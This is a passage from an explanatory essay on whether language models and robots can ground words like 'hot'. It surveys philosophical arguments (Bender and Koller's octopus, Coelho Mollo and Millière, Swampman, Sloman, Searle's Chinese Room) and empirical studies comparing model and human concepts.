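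A language model doesn't keep a table of counts. It reaches a similar arrangement by correcting its predictions. Suppose it has to complete "Careful, the stove is still ..." and gives "hot", "scalding", "cold" and "closed" a probability of 25% each. In the simplest kind of model, the text so far has an embedding too, and a word is more likely the better its embedding matches that of the text. Once the actual word turns out to be "hot", each word's embedding changes:

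change = rate × (actual − predicted) × context embedding

The actual value is 1 for "hot" and 0 for the others. So "hot" moves towards the context by 0.75 times the rate, and the other three move away from it by 0.25 times the rate. The learning robot used the same error-correction rule to predict damage. When a similar sentence ends in "scalding", that word moves in much the same direction. After millions of sentences, words that fit the same gaps have similar embeddings, and words about the same subject, such as "hot" and "stove", are also fairly close.

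The word most similar to "hot" in the table is "cold". Opposites tend to be near each other in an embedding space because people use them to describe the same things, such as fingers and kitchens. A direction in that space, such as the one from "cold" to "hot", can show which things are hot, but distance doesn't because of this closeness between opposites.

Large models also adjust a word's embedding, layer by layer, to the words around it. By the later layers, "hot" in "hot stove" has a different list of numbers from "hot" in "hot topic". This partly answers the worry that the concept of cold would have to include cold cases and the Cold War, because the network can keep the different uses apart.

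### The octopus

Whether any of this amounts to knowing what "hot" means depends on what meaning is. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs, each containing an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by using the expression. "It's hot!" could be paired with the intent to stop a child from touching a pan or to get someone to open a window.

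A language model's training text contains only the first half of each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn the relation, however much text it has. They conclude the same about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same whenever people use it, because conventional meaning also connects language to things outside language.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict how one of the islanders replies to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Bender and Koller think it could keep up small talk, because the other islander would read meaning into its replies. But if she asked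 how to use some sticks to fight off a bear, it would not know what to tell her.

In 2019 they tried a similar plea on a language model called GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models usually give sensible advice, so Coelho Mollo and Millière changed the story so that the islander might never notice the switch. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, adds that very few people know how to fight a bear either, and nobody concludes that the rest don't understand English. If the octopus also listened to two islanders who talked only about fighting bears, it could give good advice without having seen a stick.

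These replies count against the prediction more than against the principle. Bender and Koller also say that the octopus couldn't pick the right object out of several in front of it, and this still holds for a model that only receives text. Whether the model's words therefore lack meaning is a separate question. The argument covers only systems that learn purely by predicting strings, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that also learns from photographs.

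Text may not completely leave out what speakers intend. When someone in a novel shouts "It's hot!", the text often goes on to mention a hand pulled back or a window opened. A model that predicts what comes next can use such traces of what speakers wanted. Bender and Koller would say that these traces are only more form, and the disagreement is largely about whether enough form can make up for the missing intent.

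### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem. Language models calculate with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and do not follow explicit rules for symbols. But if the numbers only reflect how words occur together, it is hard to see how they could be about stoves. Part of the confusion, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, is that researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

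| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with "hot" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it is about | "Hot" and hot things |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and stored patterns of sensing or moving | "Hot" and a pattern of warming skin and a withdrawing arm |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Hot" and "burn", "cold" and "temperature" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what one of them said | A waiter asks whether "not too hot" means mild or lukewarm |
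| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "Hot" and a database of safe cooking temperatures |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Relational grounding connects words to other words, and many different webs of words could be equally consistent. Linking words to a database or to the thoughts of two people in a conversation doesn't solve it either, because the database and the thoughts must also get their meaning from somewhere. More surprisingly, they argue that sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's solution, also fails. Connecting "hot" to a stored pattern of warming skin connects one internal state to another, which doesn't explain why the pattern is about heat.

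Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. Engineers collect the recordings of millions of people and train a network to predict what comes next in them, much as a language model predicts words. The network would link the word "hot" to the nerve signals of every burn in the data. It would never have touched anything itself, and it would depend on other people's encounters with the world just as a language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the network would receive far more information about the world than text provides, but they consider this a difference of degree.

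Harnad can fairly object that his robots don't learn from recordings. A robot forms the icon of a touch because a pan is warming its sensor at that moment, so its internal states are already connected to the world as well as to each other. The thought experiment is more effective against people who think that adding sensory data to a model is enough.

The list has been useful even to people who disagree with the conclusion. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that referential grounding is the kind that matters for language models, but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

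### From hot pans to text

For their positive case, Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow from theories of how brain states come to be about things. By their own summary, the 2026 version of their paper sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information was useful. The second condition makes mistakes possible. A state whose function is to indicate heat is wrong when it occurs without any heat, whereas smoke without a fire isn't a mistake because smoke has no such function.

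A language model can meet the first condition indirectly. Hot pans burn people, people write about it, and training on that text shapes the model's parameters. People also rely on such chains of causes when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books, but a text-only model relies on them for everything.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Fine-tuning is partly meant to make answers more accurate. If someone asks whether they can pick up a pan that has just come out of the oven, the right answer depends on the pan, and fine-tuning strengthens internal states that help the model answer correctly. They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game developed internal states that track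 the positions of the pieces, and changing those states changed the models' predictions.

The argument from fine-tuning seems weaker than it first looks, because graders usually haven't touched the pan. Fine-tuning rewards answers that match graders' beliefs, which are mostly accurate about kitchen pans but can be wrong. If graders all believed that wood burns skin faster than metal, training would favour that false answer.

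A reader of the summary objected that engineers also adjust an ordinary controller until its internal states guide it successfully, so it is hard to see what is special about a language model. The same could be said of the threshold robot's temperature variable, which a programmer created to carry information about pans. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't claim that a system with grounded states understands anything or has a mind.

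A model's concepts may only partly match human ones. An internal state that improves predictions about "hot" might track some mixture of temperature, spiciness and popularity that people have no word for.

### Whether there is a problem at all

Gubelmann thinks this search for a connection is a mistake. He traces the symbol grounding problem to a theory that people think in an unconscious inner language. Nobody uses such a language in public, so it is unclear what gives its symbols their meaning. In his view, English doesn't have this problem because its speakers follow shared norms about when to say what, and those norms give "this is hot" its meaning. A language model can learn the norms from the patterns they leave in text.

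Gubelmann argues that a model's internal vectors would need grounding only if they worked like the symbols of an inner language, and he sees no reason to think they do. The usual reasons for thinking that people have such a language are that they can form endlessly many sentences and reason systematically from one thought to another. In 2024 he judged that language models weren't particularly good at such reasoning and that nobody had shown they could form endlessly many sentences. He acknowledges that better evidence of symbols inside the models would reopen the question. Models have since become much better at deductive reasoning, so this part of his argument needs new support.

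His account of norms also has difficulty with words like "hot". One norm for the word is to apply it to hot things and not to others. Someone who discusses heat perfectly but can't tell a hot pan from a cold one has learned many of the word's norms, yet can't follow this one without help.

In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad similarly separates how useful a tool is from what it understands. He writes that to understand words and mean them, a system must be able to detect and interact with the things they refer to, as a robot can. It needs this ability for at least a grounding set of words, like those in the dictionary study. He thinks meaning probably requires feeling as well, but says he can't explain how feeling arises.

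On Harnad's view, a text-only model has no grounded words, but it might need to ground only a small part of its vocabulary through sensors and actions. Robots that use language models are a practical example, since they connect some words to sensors and actions.

### Borrowing other people's grounding

A middle position is that language models avoid the grounding problem because people have already connected words to the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and two co-authors, compares two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. The person can consult reliable text and interpret it, or prompt a model and interpret the text it produces. People can also learn about the world directly through experience, such as by looking at snow to find out its colour, but the model has no equivalent route.

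The comparison yields a precise definition of success. Let P(human) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable text in a given situation, and P(AI) the set that the model's answer expresses. The answer is sound if

P(AI) ⊆ P(human)

which means that every claim in the answer is also in the human set. Any claim outside that set is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. For example, a model that has no information about someone's kitchen might say that the pan on their stove is hot. If the pan really is hot, this is a lucky guess, and it still counts as a hallucination.

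Ambiguous questions make soundness harder. One person who types "Is it still hot?" might be asking about a pan that came off the stove five minutes ago, and another about the weather in Madrid. If the model can't tell which, it can safely claim only what a well-informed person could claim in both situations, which may be very little.

Floridi and his co-authors agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière that any connection the model has to the world comes through people, but the two groups disagree about whether that connection is enough for the model's states to be about anything. Several philosophers think it is, at least for the words a model produces. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, for example, argue that the words in the training text have histories of use that link them to things. A person can refer to Napoleon without having met him because earlier speakers passed on the name.

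Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this but thinks it explains too little, because a history connects a word to a thing without showing how a model uses the connection. Rhee, a physicist, proposes that a word refers through a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, feelings, inferences, uses and corrections. The profile of "hot" would include burns and thermometers as well as chili, and the surrounding words would determine which parts matter. Training turns the parts of the profile that people have put into words into relations among the model's numbers.

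Rhee concludes that language models may have a limited, derivative kind of reference. His evidence includes patterns inside models that respond to particular entities or emotions, and he calls this evidence indirect. For "hot", a text-based profile would contain what people have written about burns but not the part of a person's profile that comes from being burned. How much this omission matters depends partly on how closely concepts learned from text match people's own.

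### Comparing similarity structures

Researchers can compare a person's concept of heat with a model's by comparing their similarity structures, since the two have no common units that would allow a number-by-number comparison. A similarity structure is the full set of judgements or distances measuring how alike the items in a set are. Researchers usually get people's similarity structures by asking them to rate pairs of items, and they can get a model's from the cosine similarities between embeddings or from its answers to the same questions.

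Suppose people rate how alike four objects are on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model's embeddings give the following cosines:

| Pair | People's rating | Rank | Model's cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cube and snowball | 9 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Kettle and radiator | 7 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Kettle and ice cube | 3 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Radiator and ice cube | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Kettle and snowball | 1 | 5 | 0.15 | 5 |
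| Radiator and snowball | 0 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. With n pairs and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, and no ties, it is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Only two pairs differ in rank, each by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. The one mistake is that the model treats the kettle as more like an ice cube than like a radiator, perhaps because writing about kitchens mentions both kettles and ice cubes. A high overall correlation can therefore hide an error about temperature, the property that matters here.

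*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many comparisons of this kind. In one, Du and colleagues used 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects, in which people or a model picked the odd one out of a group. Picking the snowball from a kettle, a radiator and a snowball, for example, suggests that the kettle and the radiator are the most alike. From these choices, the researchers built three 66-dimensional spaces, one each for people, a text model and a model that also takes images. The models' spaces were strongly similar to the human one, and many of their dimensions were easy to interpret, such as one for animals.

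In another comparison, a program matched pictures to words using only the distances among the pictures and the distances among the words, with no examples of correct pairs. With ten kinds of object, it classified 51.1% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Agreement with brain recordings can be much weaker. When people listened to stories, the similarities among their brain responses to the words had an average correlation of only about 0.09 with the similarities among a context-sensitive text model's representations of the words.

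Ramidi and Scharp doubt that these results reveal a single true structure of reality. The structures might be alike because the methods for making embeddings are alike, because human brains produced or selected all the data, or because all the data comes from life on Earth. For a household robot, a structure shaped by human life may be what people want. A separate objection is that two structures can match perfectly without either being about anything.

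### What text reveals about the senses

Of the things people sense, colour seems to be the one language models learn best from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with their codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue on a screen. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for colour names that weren't among the examples. Another study found that the arrangement of colour words in language models partly matches a standard map of how people perceive colours. Web pages contain many colour codes, though, so text may hold more precise information about colour than about how things feel.

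In a 2024 study, Raja Marjieh and colleagues tested a wider range of senses. They asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, speech consonants, tastes and musical timbres, all described in text. The judgements correlated with people's in all six areas. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral arrangement of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart are close together. So text carries a surprising amount of information about experiences the models never had, though the study didn't test temperature.

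In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from more than 4,000 people. The models' ratings were most like people's on features unrelated to sensing and moving, such as how emotional a word is. They were less similar on sensory features, which concern how strongly people experience something through each sense, and least similar on motor features, which concern how much people use parts of the body such as the hands or the mouth.

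Pulling a hand away from a stove is partly a motor experience, so this suggests that text-based models have a less complete concept of heat than people do. But the sensory ratings measure how much someone experiences a thing by touch or inside the body, not whether it is hot or cold. "Hot" and "cold" could have the same ratings on every question, so a model's scores don't show whether it can distinguish them.

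In 2022 Gabriel Grand and colleagues found some more direct evidence in a simpler kind of word embedding. They drew lines through the embedding space between words for opposite ends of a scale, such as "small" and "big", and measured where the names of animals, cities and other things fell along each line. Temperature was one of the scales. Across all the scales, the positions agreed with people's ratings for many combinations of scale and category, but not all. This shows that text can supply some knowledge of which things are hot, but it doesn't show how close a model's concept comes to felt heat. A stricter test would use cases such as the spoon and the pan, where felt heat doesn't match temperature.

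The results on adding images to training are mixed. In Xu's study, models that had also learned from images were more like people on features related to vision. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had also learned from images, didn't necessarily do better on visual judgements. The studies used different tasks, and models that take images usually differ from text-only models in other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of the images.

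Ordinary images can help a model learn about heat only indirectly. A photograph can show steam, a red glow or an oven glove, but a black pan looks the same at 20 °C and at 200 °C. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model trained on images might learn only patterns among pixels, and attaching a language model to a separate robot controller doesn't by itself change what the model's words refer to. They consider newer robot models more promising, because training on images, movements and success together can favour internal states that help the robot act correctly.

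### A circuit that links scenes to words

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to study how a model connects a word to a scene while it is running, which comparisons of finished models don't show. Their text came from transcripts of people talking with children, which include notes about what was happening. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To the model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as "book" and "lamp", so any link between them had to come from training.

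For the test, a note might mention that a child asked for a new book, and the child would then say, "I love this ...". The researchers measured the model's surprisal at the spoken word "book", which is −log(probability) and gets larger as the word becomes less expected. They then replaced the book in the note with other objects and calculated:

gain = average surprisal with other objects − surprisal with the matching object

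If the model gave "book" a probability of 10% after the matching note and 1% after every other note, the gain would be 2.3 with natural logarithms. The test used 100 common nouns, with ten sentence patterns for each and the other 99 nouns as replacements.

The gain grew during training in transformers, the design behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It barely grew in the LSTM, an older design that compresses all earlier text into a running summary and can't look up an earlier word. In transformers and Mamba-2, how often a word's two tokens had appeared near each other explained much of the gain early in training but less later, so the models must have learned more than a list of frequent pairs.

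Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of a 12-layer transformer responsible for this. Its attention heads are small units that copy information from one position in the text to another. Some heads in the middle layers, mostly around layers 7 and 8, carried information from the object in the note to the position just before the missing word. The researchers called these aggregate heads and switched them off to check that they mattered:

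| What the researchers switched off | Average surprisal at the right word |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.77 |
| The same number of other heads, chosen at random | 4.76 |
| The aggregate heads, about seven on average | 5.62 |

The increase of 0.85, measured in natural logarithms, means that the typical probability of the right word fell by more than half. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model uses these heads to predict the word.

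In a second version, the researchers replaced the notes with photographs, which they converted into numbers using a vision network that had never learned from text. They created mismatched photographs by using another program to paint over the object. The gain was smaller but followed the same pattern. Switching off the aggregate heads near the end of training raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The researchers also found heads that behave this way in LLaVA, a full-sized model for images and text, but haven't yet tested them as systematically.

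"Grounding" has a narrow meaning in the version with notes. A person watched the child, recognised the book and wrote the word down, so the model only had to link one token to another. This is relational grounding, one of the five kinds, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be seen as "symbol binding". The version with photographs is closer to Harnad's idea, because no person has named the object for the model.

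Neither version tested heat. A note that someone touched a hot stove could make the spoken word "hot" more likely, but the note would be the model's only information about temperature. An experiment could replace the notes with readings from a skin thermometer and make "hot" the missing word. Switching off attention heads would then show whether the model used the readings or relied on the other words in the sentence.

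## Does a concept's origin matter, or only its structure?

Suppose robot A spends a year in a kitchen, touching things and hearing people talk about them, and forms a good concept of heat. An engineer then copies every connection strength in A's network into robot B, which has the same kind of body but has never sensed anything. When B touches its first stove, it pulls back its arm and says "hot", just as A would. B didn't form this concept itself. The engineer put it there in a few seconds, much as a programmer types in a threshold of 60, though nobody wrote the concept by hand.

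Companies routinely train one network and install copies of it in thousands of machines. If B means heat by "hot", then the learning robot differs from the threshold robot in the structure of its concept and in how that structure connects to the world, and it doesn't matter who put the concept there. If B doesn't mean heat, then two robots with identical connections can mean different things because of their pasts. The puzzle is hardest at B's first touch, because B soon has a history of its own.

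### Meaning that comes from the past

Lancaster University's *The causal-historical approach to how machine states may get meaning* quotes the simplest account of this kind, on which an internal state refers to a thing if that thing figures "appropriately" in the state's origin. Hot stoves shaped A's connections, and A's connections determined B's, so B probably qualifies. But that depends on what "appropriately" means, because the electricity that powered A's computer also helped to cause B's connections, and "hot" isn't about electricity.

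Philosophers who appeal to a concept's origin mostly do so to explain how someone can misapply it. Suppose A has come to say "hot" near red aprons as well as near stoves. If a concept is about whatever triggers it, then A's concept is about things that are hot or near a red apron, and A has never been wrong. Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, raise this objection against Harnad and several philosophers. Their example is someone who, at night, mistakes a pattern of shadows for a person.

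The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a learning period fixes what a concept is about. While a teacher is correcting A, its internal state occurs when things are hot, which makes the state about heat. After the lessons, the state can be mistaken, because it can occur when nothing is hot. Christiansen and Chater reply that any finite set of lessons fits many concepts. If A never encountered a cold pan beside a red apron during its lessons, the lessons fit "hot" and "hot or near a red apron" equally well. Only A's responses to new cases show which of these it learned, and if it gets those cases wrong, it seems never to have learned "hot".

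Counting only the clear cases doesn't help either, because picking them out requires already knowing what the concept is. If the concept is "hot", the clear cases are those without aprons to confuse the robot. But if it is "hot or near a red apron", cases without aprons leave out half of what the concept covers.

Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, relied on purpose instead of correlation. A heart is for pumping blood, even when it fails to, because pumping blood helped earlier hearts get reproduced. Similarly, A's state is for indicating heat if learning kept it because it indicated heat. Responding to aprons was never part of why learning kept the state, so A is mistaken when an apron sets it off. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the same idea in their argument about language models.

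People who agree that history matters can still disagree about B. Hearts inherit their purpose from earlier hearts, and B's connections are likewise copies of connections that worked. On Millikan's account, B's state is therefore probably for indicating heat from the start. But Dretske later argued that what a state indicates can explain an individual's behaviour only if that individual learned to use the state because of what it indicates. B has learned nothing yet, so on this view its first withdrawal is more like an instinct.

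In 1987 Donald Davidson told a story about a creature that lacks the inheritance as well. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to his house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson says that Swampman doesn't recognise anyone and doesn't mean anything by its words, because it never learned them from the things they are about.

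The robot version is robot C, which gets exactly A's connections through a random memory fault. In the small network with six channels and 15 links, if each link could be any whole number from −4 to 4, the chance of this would be 1 in 9¹⁵, or about 1 in 200 trillion, and in a network of useful size it would never happen. The accounts still have to cover this case, and both Dretske and Millikan accept that C's state would not be about heat at first. Sloman (2002) disagrees in *Getting meaning off the ground*. He holds that how the machinery came to exist is irrelevant to what it does now, and that a system assembled all at once, by a designer or by chance, would support the same states as one that evolved.

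No test of the robots as they are now could distinguish B from C, and both pull back from the stove for the same physical reasons as A. This is a serious problem for history-based accounts if meaning is meant to explain what a robot does. Their defenders can answer that these accounts instead explain which responses count as mistakes. Similarly, a heart's ancestry has no effect on its next beat, but biologists still call a heart faulty because of what hearts are for.

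A state's history can also supply the wrong standard for judging it when the body changes. Suppose temperatures above 85 °C damaged A's gripper, but B has a hand that is safe up to 200 °C. B touches a pan at 120 °C, says "too hot to touch" and pulls back. B is right by the standard of what the state was for in A, but this is a false alarm given B's own needs, and an engineer who wants B to carry the pan will want to correct it.

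### No meaning from outside

Harnad's account seems to count B as grounded, because it allows for innate detectors. He calls the connection between a detector and the objects it picks out "purely causal". However, he also says that this connection depends partly on internal changes from "a history of behavioral interactions" with those objects, and B has no such history. His 1990 paper doesn't settle the matter. But B passes his two tests for grounding, one formal and one behavioural, if A does, because neither test depends on the past.

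Harnad (2010), in *Symbol Grounding Problem*, is more concerned with how much a system can do. A toy robot that has only the symbols "go" and "stop" and moves until it bumps into something counts as grounded, but only trivially. By this standard the threshold robot's HOT is grounded too, but the robot can't do the other things that A and B can do with the concept, such as expect a glow or recognise a harmless radiator.

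A much stricter requirement comes from Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 2005 review of eight proposed solutions. They call it the zero semantical commitment condition, and it has three parts:

1. The agent can't start with any meanings already installed.
2. Nobody who already has meanings can supply them from outside.
3. The agent can have other resources, such as sensors, motors and learning algorithms, as long as these don't already contain meanings.

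B fails the second part, because its concept came from a robot that already had it. Taddeo and Floridi would also fail A. They imagine a robot called PERC, which has a camera and has to form the category "quadruped animal". If its network learns from labelled pictures, people supply the labels. If it looks for groups in unlabelled pictures, its designers have still built in biases and feature detectors, and someone has to check whether the groups make sense. Even if PERC uses one horse to stand for all horses, it needs a way to tell that the horse's four legs matter and its white colour doesn't. In A's case, people supplied the word "hot", and a designer decided which signal would count as damage.

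Taddeo and Floridi conclude that all eight strategies fail, though they say any of them could still work in practice. In 2007 they offered their own solution, which starts with internal states that correlate with a robot's actions, such as its movements as it follows a wall. A second part of the robot attaches symbols to those states. Taddeo and Floridi say the robot has no goal that would give the symbols meaning from outside.

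Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no solution can meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition, including their own. A symbol can be used rightly or wrongly, so a system that has symbols needs a criterion for success, and therefore a goal. If the wall-following robot has a goal, someone built it in, and Taddeo and Floridi object to built-in criteria for success in other people's robots. If it has no goal, it is like a sunflower turning to the sun, and nothing it does could make an internal state a symbol.

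People would have trouble meeting the condition too. A baby is born with heat-sensitive nerve endings and an aversion to burns, and it learns the word "hot" from adults who already know what it means. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that the nerve endings are only sensors, which the third part allows, but then A's thermometer and damage signal should be allowed too. The condition raises a real puzzle about how meaning could begin, but it doesn't help us decide which kitchen robots mean heat.

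### Theories first, sensors second

Some words have meaning although nothing in the world has ever matched them. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists believed that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Caloric doesn't exist, so it never caused anyone to feel heat. Christiansen and Chater use phlogiston and unicorns to make the same point against any theory in which symbols get their meaning from what they correlate with.

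Harnad answers that people build concepts of nonexistent things out of grounded ones, as "unicorn" combines "horse" and "horn". Christiansen and Chater reply that this works only if every word for a nonexistent thing has a definition. In that case, any word without a definition must refer to something real, so linguists could find out what exists by studying words. They think this is absurd, and add that psychologists have found hardly any everyday concepts with strict definitions. Caloric isn't a good counterexample to Harnad, since it has quite a clear definition. But the definition comes from a theory about what the fluid does, and someone who has never touched anything hot can understand that theory.

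Sloman, a computer scientist and philosopher, thinks most meaning works this way. He regards symbol grounding as a new version of concept empiricism, the theory that people get all their simple concepts from experiencing examples and define the rest in terms of the simple ones. Following Kant, he objects that having an experience already requires concepts. To register that a pan is hot, for instance, a robot has to treat the pan as an object with a surface, and warmth as something that can vary across that surface.

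Sloman proposes instead that the relations within a system of concepts give each concept a partly indefinite meaning. Sensors and actions then make the meaning more definite, a process he calls symbol tethering. His main example is people who have been blind from birth. They know what surfaces are and that a surface's properties can vary from place to place, so he thinks they already have most of what they need to understand talk about colours. He treats warmth as another property of this kind. On this view, B has much of the concept of heat even before anyone plugs in its sensors, and a language model that has learned only from text may have much of it too.

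Geometry shows how relations can leave a meaning open. One kind of geometry has these two axioms:

- Any two points lie on exactly one line.
- Any two lines meet at exactly one point.

Swapping "point" and "line" and adjusting the verbs turns each axiom into the other. The axioms therefore can't determine which word refers to points. Pointing at an actual point and using one of the words for it would be enough to determine this.

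The six-channel robot makes it possible to count how much relations and tethers each contribute. After the fourth touch, its links are 4 within each group and 0 between the groups. Suppose someone has these numbers but has lost the labels for the channels. There are 720 ways to put six labels on six channels. The links leave 72 of them, because the three channels in each group can change places in six ways and the two groups can also swap (6 × 6 × 2). Tracing wires to their sensors rules out the rest:

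| Wires traced so far | Ways left to place the labels |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Skin warming | 12 |
| Skin warming and damage | 4 |
| Skin warming, damage and glow | 2 |
| Skin warming, damage, glow and vapour | 1 |

Without the links, placing every label would require tracing five wires instead of four, so the links remove the need to trace only one. This gives Sloman little support, but the network is unusually symmetrical. If all 15 links had different strengths, someone who knew how strongly each pair of signals goes together in the kitchen could place every label without tracing any wires.

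That person would still need to know what the links represent. The mathematician Max Newman explained why this matters in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Take some objects and a relation among them, written as a set R of ordered pairs. Take any other collection with the same number of members, and match each object a with a different member f(a). Then define a new relation on the second collection:

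R′ = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) is in R}

The second collection now has the same structure as the first. For example, if a kettle is hotter than a mug and the mug is hotter than a pan, R contains the pairs (kettle, mug), (mug, pan) and (kettle, pan). If we match the kettle, mug and pan with Tuesday, the Moon and the number seven, R′ contains the pairs (Tuesday, Moon), (Moon, seven) and (Tuesday, seven). So if we say only that the world has a certain structure, without saying which relation has it, we have said only how many things there are.

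If B's concept were about whatever fits its pattern of links, it would therefore be about almost anything. The usual reply is that only real relations count, such as one thing causing another, and not arbitrary lists of pairs. This is reasonable, but it relies on more than structure. Sloman's theory survives the objection because it includes tethers, but he seems to underrate them when he says that they merely refine meanings that the system's own mechanisms have mostly created. There is no meaning to refine until something determines which relations the links stand for.

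Christiansen and Chater similarly point out that a neural network's internal patterns reflect the structure of the numbers it receives, but not what the numbers are about. The +1s and −1s for the robot's four touches could just as well record three signs of rain and three signs of wind on four different days. Christiansen and Chater also complained that few networks had been trained on real sensory data, and that those attempts had usually failed. The touch experiments have since made that complaint out of date. It's much harder to claim that the signal is about rain when a pan is warming the robot's fingertip.

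Changing the wires can change what a copied structure is about. Suppose a technician sets up a six-channel version of B with the heat and harm wires crossed: warming with damage, glow with vapour, and the word "hot" with the withdrawal of the arm. Because the links are symmetrical, B still behaves exactly as A does, but the units that respond to heat in A respond to harm in B. If the units kept the meanings they had in A, B would constantly misrepresent its surroundings without making any errors in its behaviour. It seems better to say their meanings have changed. Millikan could agree, since learning kept A's links because of what they did with A's wiring, and copying the links alone might not pass on their purpose.

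### The man inside the robot

If connection matters this much, a working fingertip might support the robot reply to Searle's Chinese Room, which says that a computer could understand if it controlled a body with senses and limbs. Searle responded by imagining the man from the room inside the robot. Some of his sheets of Chinese now come from a camera, and some of the sheets he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. According to Müller, Searle's view is that the sensors supply "just more Chinese".

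In the kitchen, the man might get a sheet showing the fingertip's voltage. His rulebook tells him what arithmetic to do and which symbol to hand out if the result is above 60. When he hands it out, the arm pulls back from the pan, but he doesn't know that anything is hot.

Searle thought that some machines can understand. Rapaport (1985) quotes him as saying that our bodies and brains are, in an important sense, machines that do. But he claimed that understanding requires causal powers like those of the brain, and that running a program isn't enough to provide them.

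Harnad replied in 1989 that the man no longer does everything the robot does. Sensing involves transduction, which turns physical energy such as heat into a signal. A program can calculate what a thermometer would read, but a hot pan can't warm a simulated thermometer. In Searle's story, something outside the man turns the warmth of the pan into marks on paper. To do that himself, he would have to touch the pan, and he would then find out what the symbol was about. So his ignorance inside the room doesn't show that the whole robot lacks understanding.

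This seems right, but it applies to very little of the robot. A's electronics turn the fingertip's voltage into a number almost immediately, and everything after that is arithmetic the man could do on paper. Harnad wanted much more of the system to be nonsymbolic, including the icons and detectors. Haikonen's XCR-1, which has associative circuits instead of a program, comes closer. But it isn't clear why meaning should depend on how far into the robot the nonsymbolic part extends. If it depends instead on an unbroken causal path from the pan to the arm, a robot with a converter at the fingertip already has one.

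Transduction also limits copying. The engineer can send A's connection strengths to B as a file, but B needs its own fingertip to convert heat into signals.

### Whether meaning heat requires feeling it

When the man puts his finger on the pan, he learns that it is hot, and it also hurts. Harnad has come to think that grounding is necessary for meaning but not sufficient, and that the missing part is feeling. In his view, it feels like something to say "the pan is hot" and mean it. A robot could detect hot pans, avoid them and describe them correctly, but if it felt nothing, he would say that it didn't mean what it said.

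Harnad doubts that a robot could do everything a person does for a lifetime without feeling anything, but he says that nobody could check, and that nobody can explain why such a robot would or wouldn't feel. The philosopher John Campbell suggested to him that the feeling of meaning something is a by-product of grasping the meaning, having sensory awareness and having an emotional life, and isn't what makes the words meaningful. Harnad's examples don't rule this out, because in people grasping a meaning and having the feeling always occur together.

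Harnad claims that meaning anything requires some feeling. The separate claim that meaning heat requires feeling heat looks false. A few people are born unable to feel pain or temperature, and they can still learn that stoves are hot and that they need to check their bathwater. They may understand less about why other people fear burns, but it would be odd to say they don't know what "hot" means.

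Haikonen believes that the right kind of machine could have experiences. In his view, an experience is how a system's own sensory signals appear to it when it uses them directly, without first turning them into numbers or symbols that need interpreting. He therefore thinks that associative circuits like XCR-1's could support consciousness and that ordinary programs couldn't. He explains pain by its effects on the whole system, such as seizing attention, disrupting other activity and driving the system to get away.

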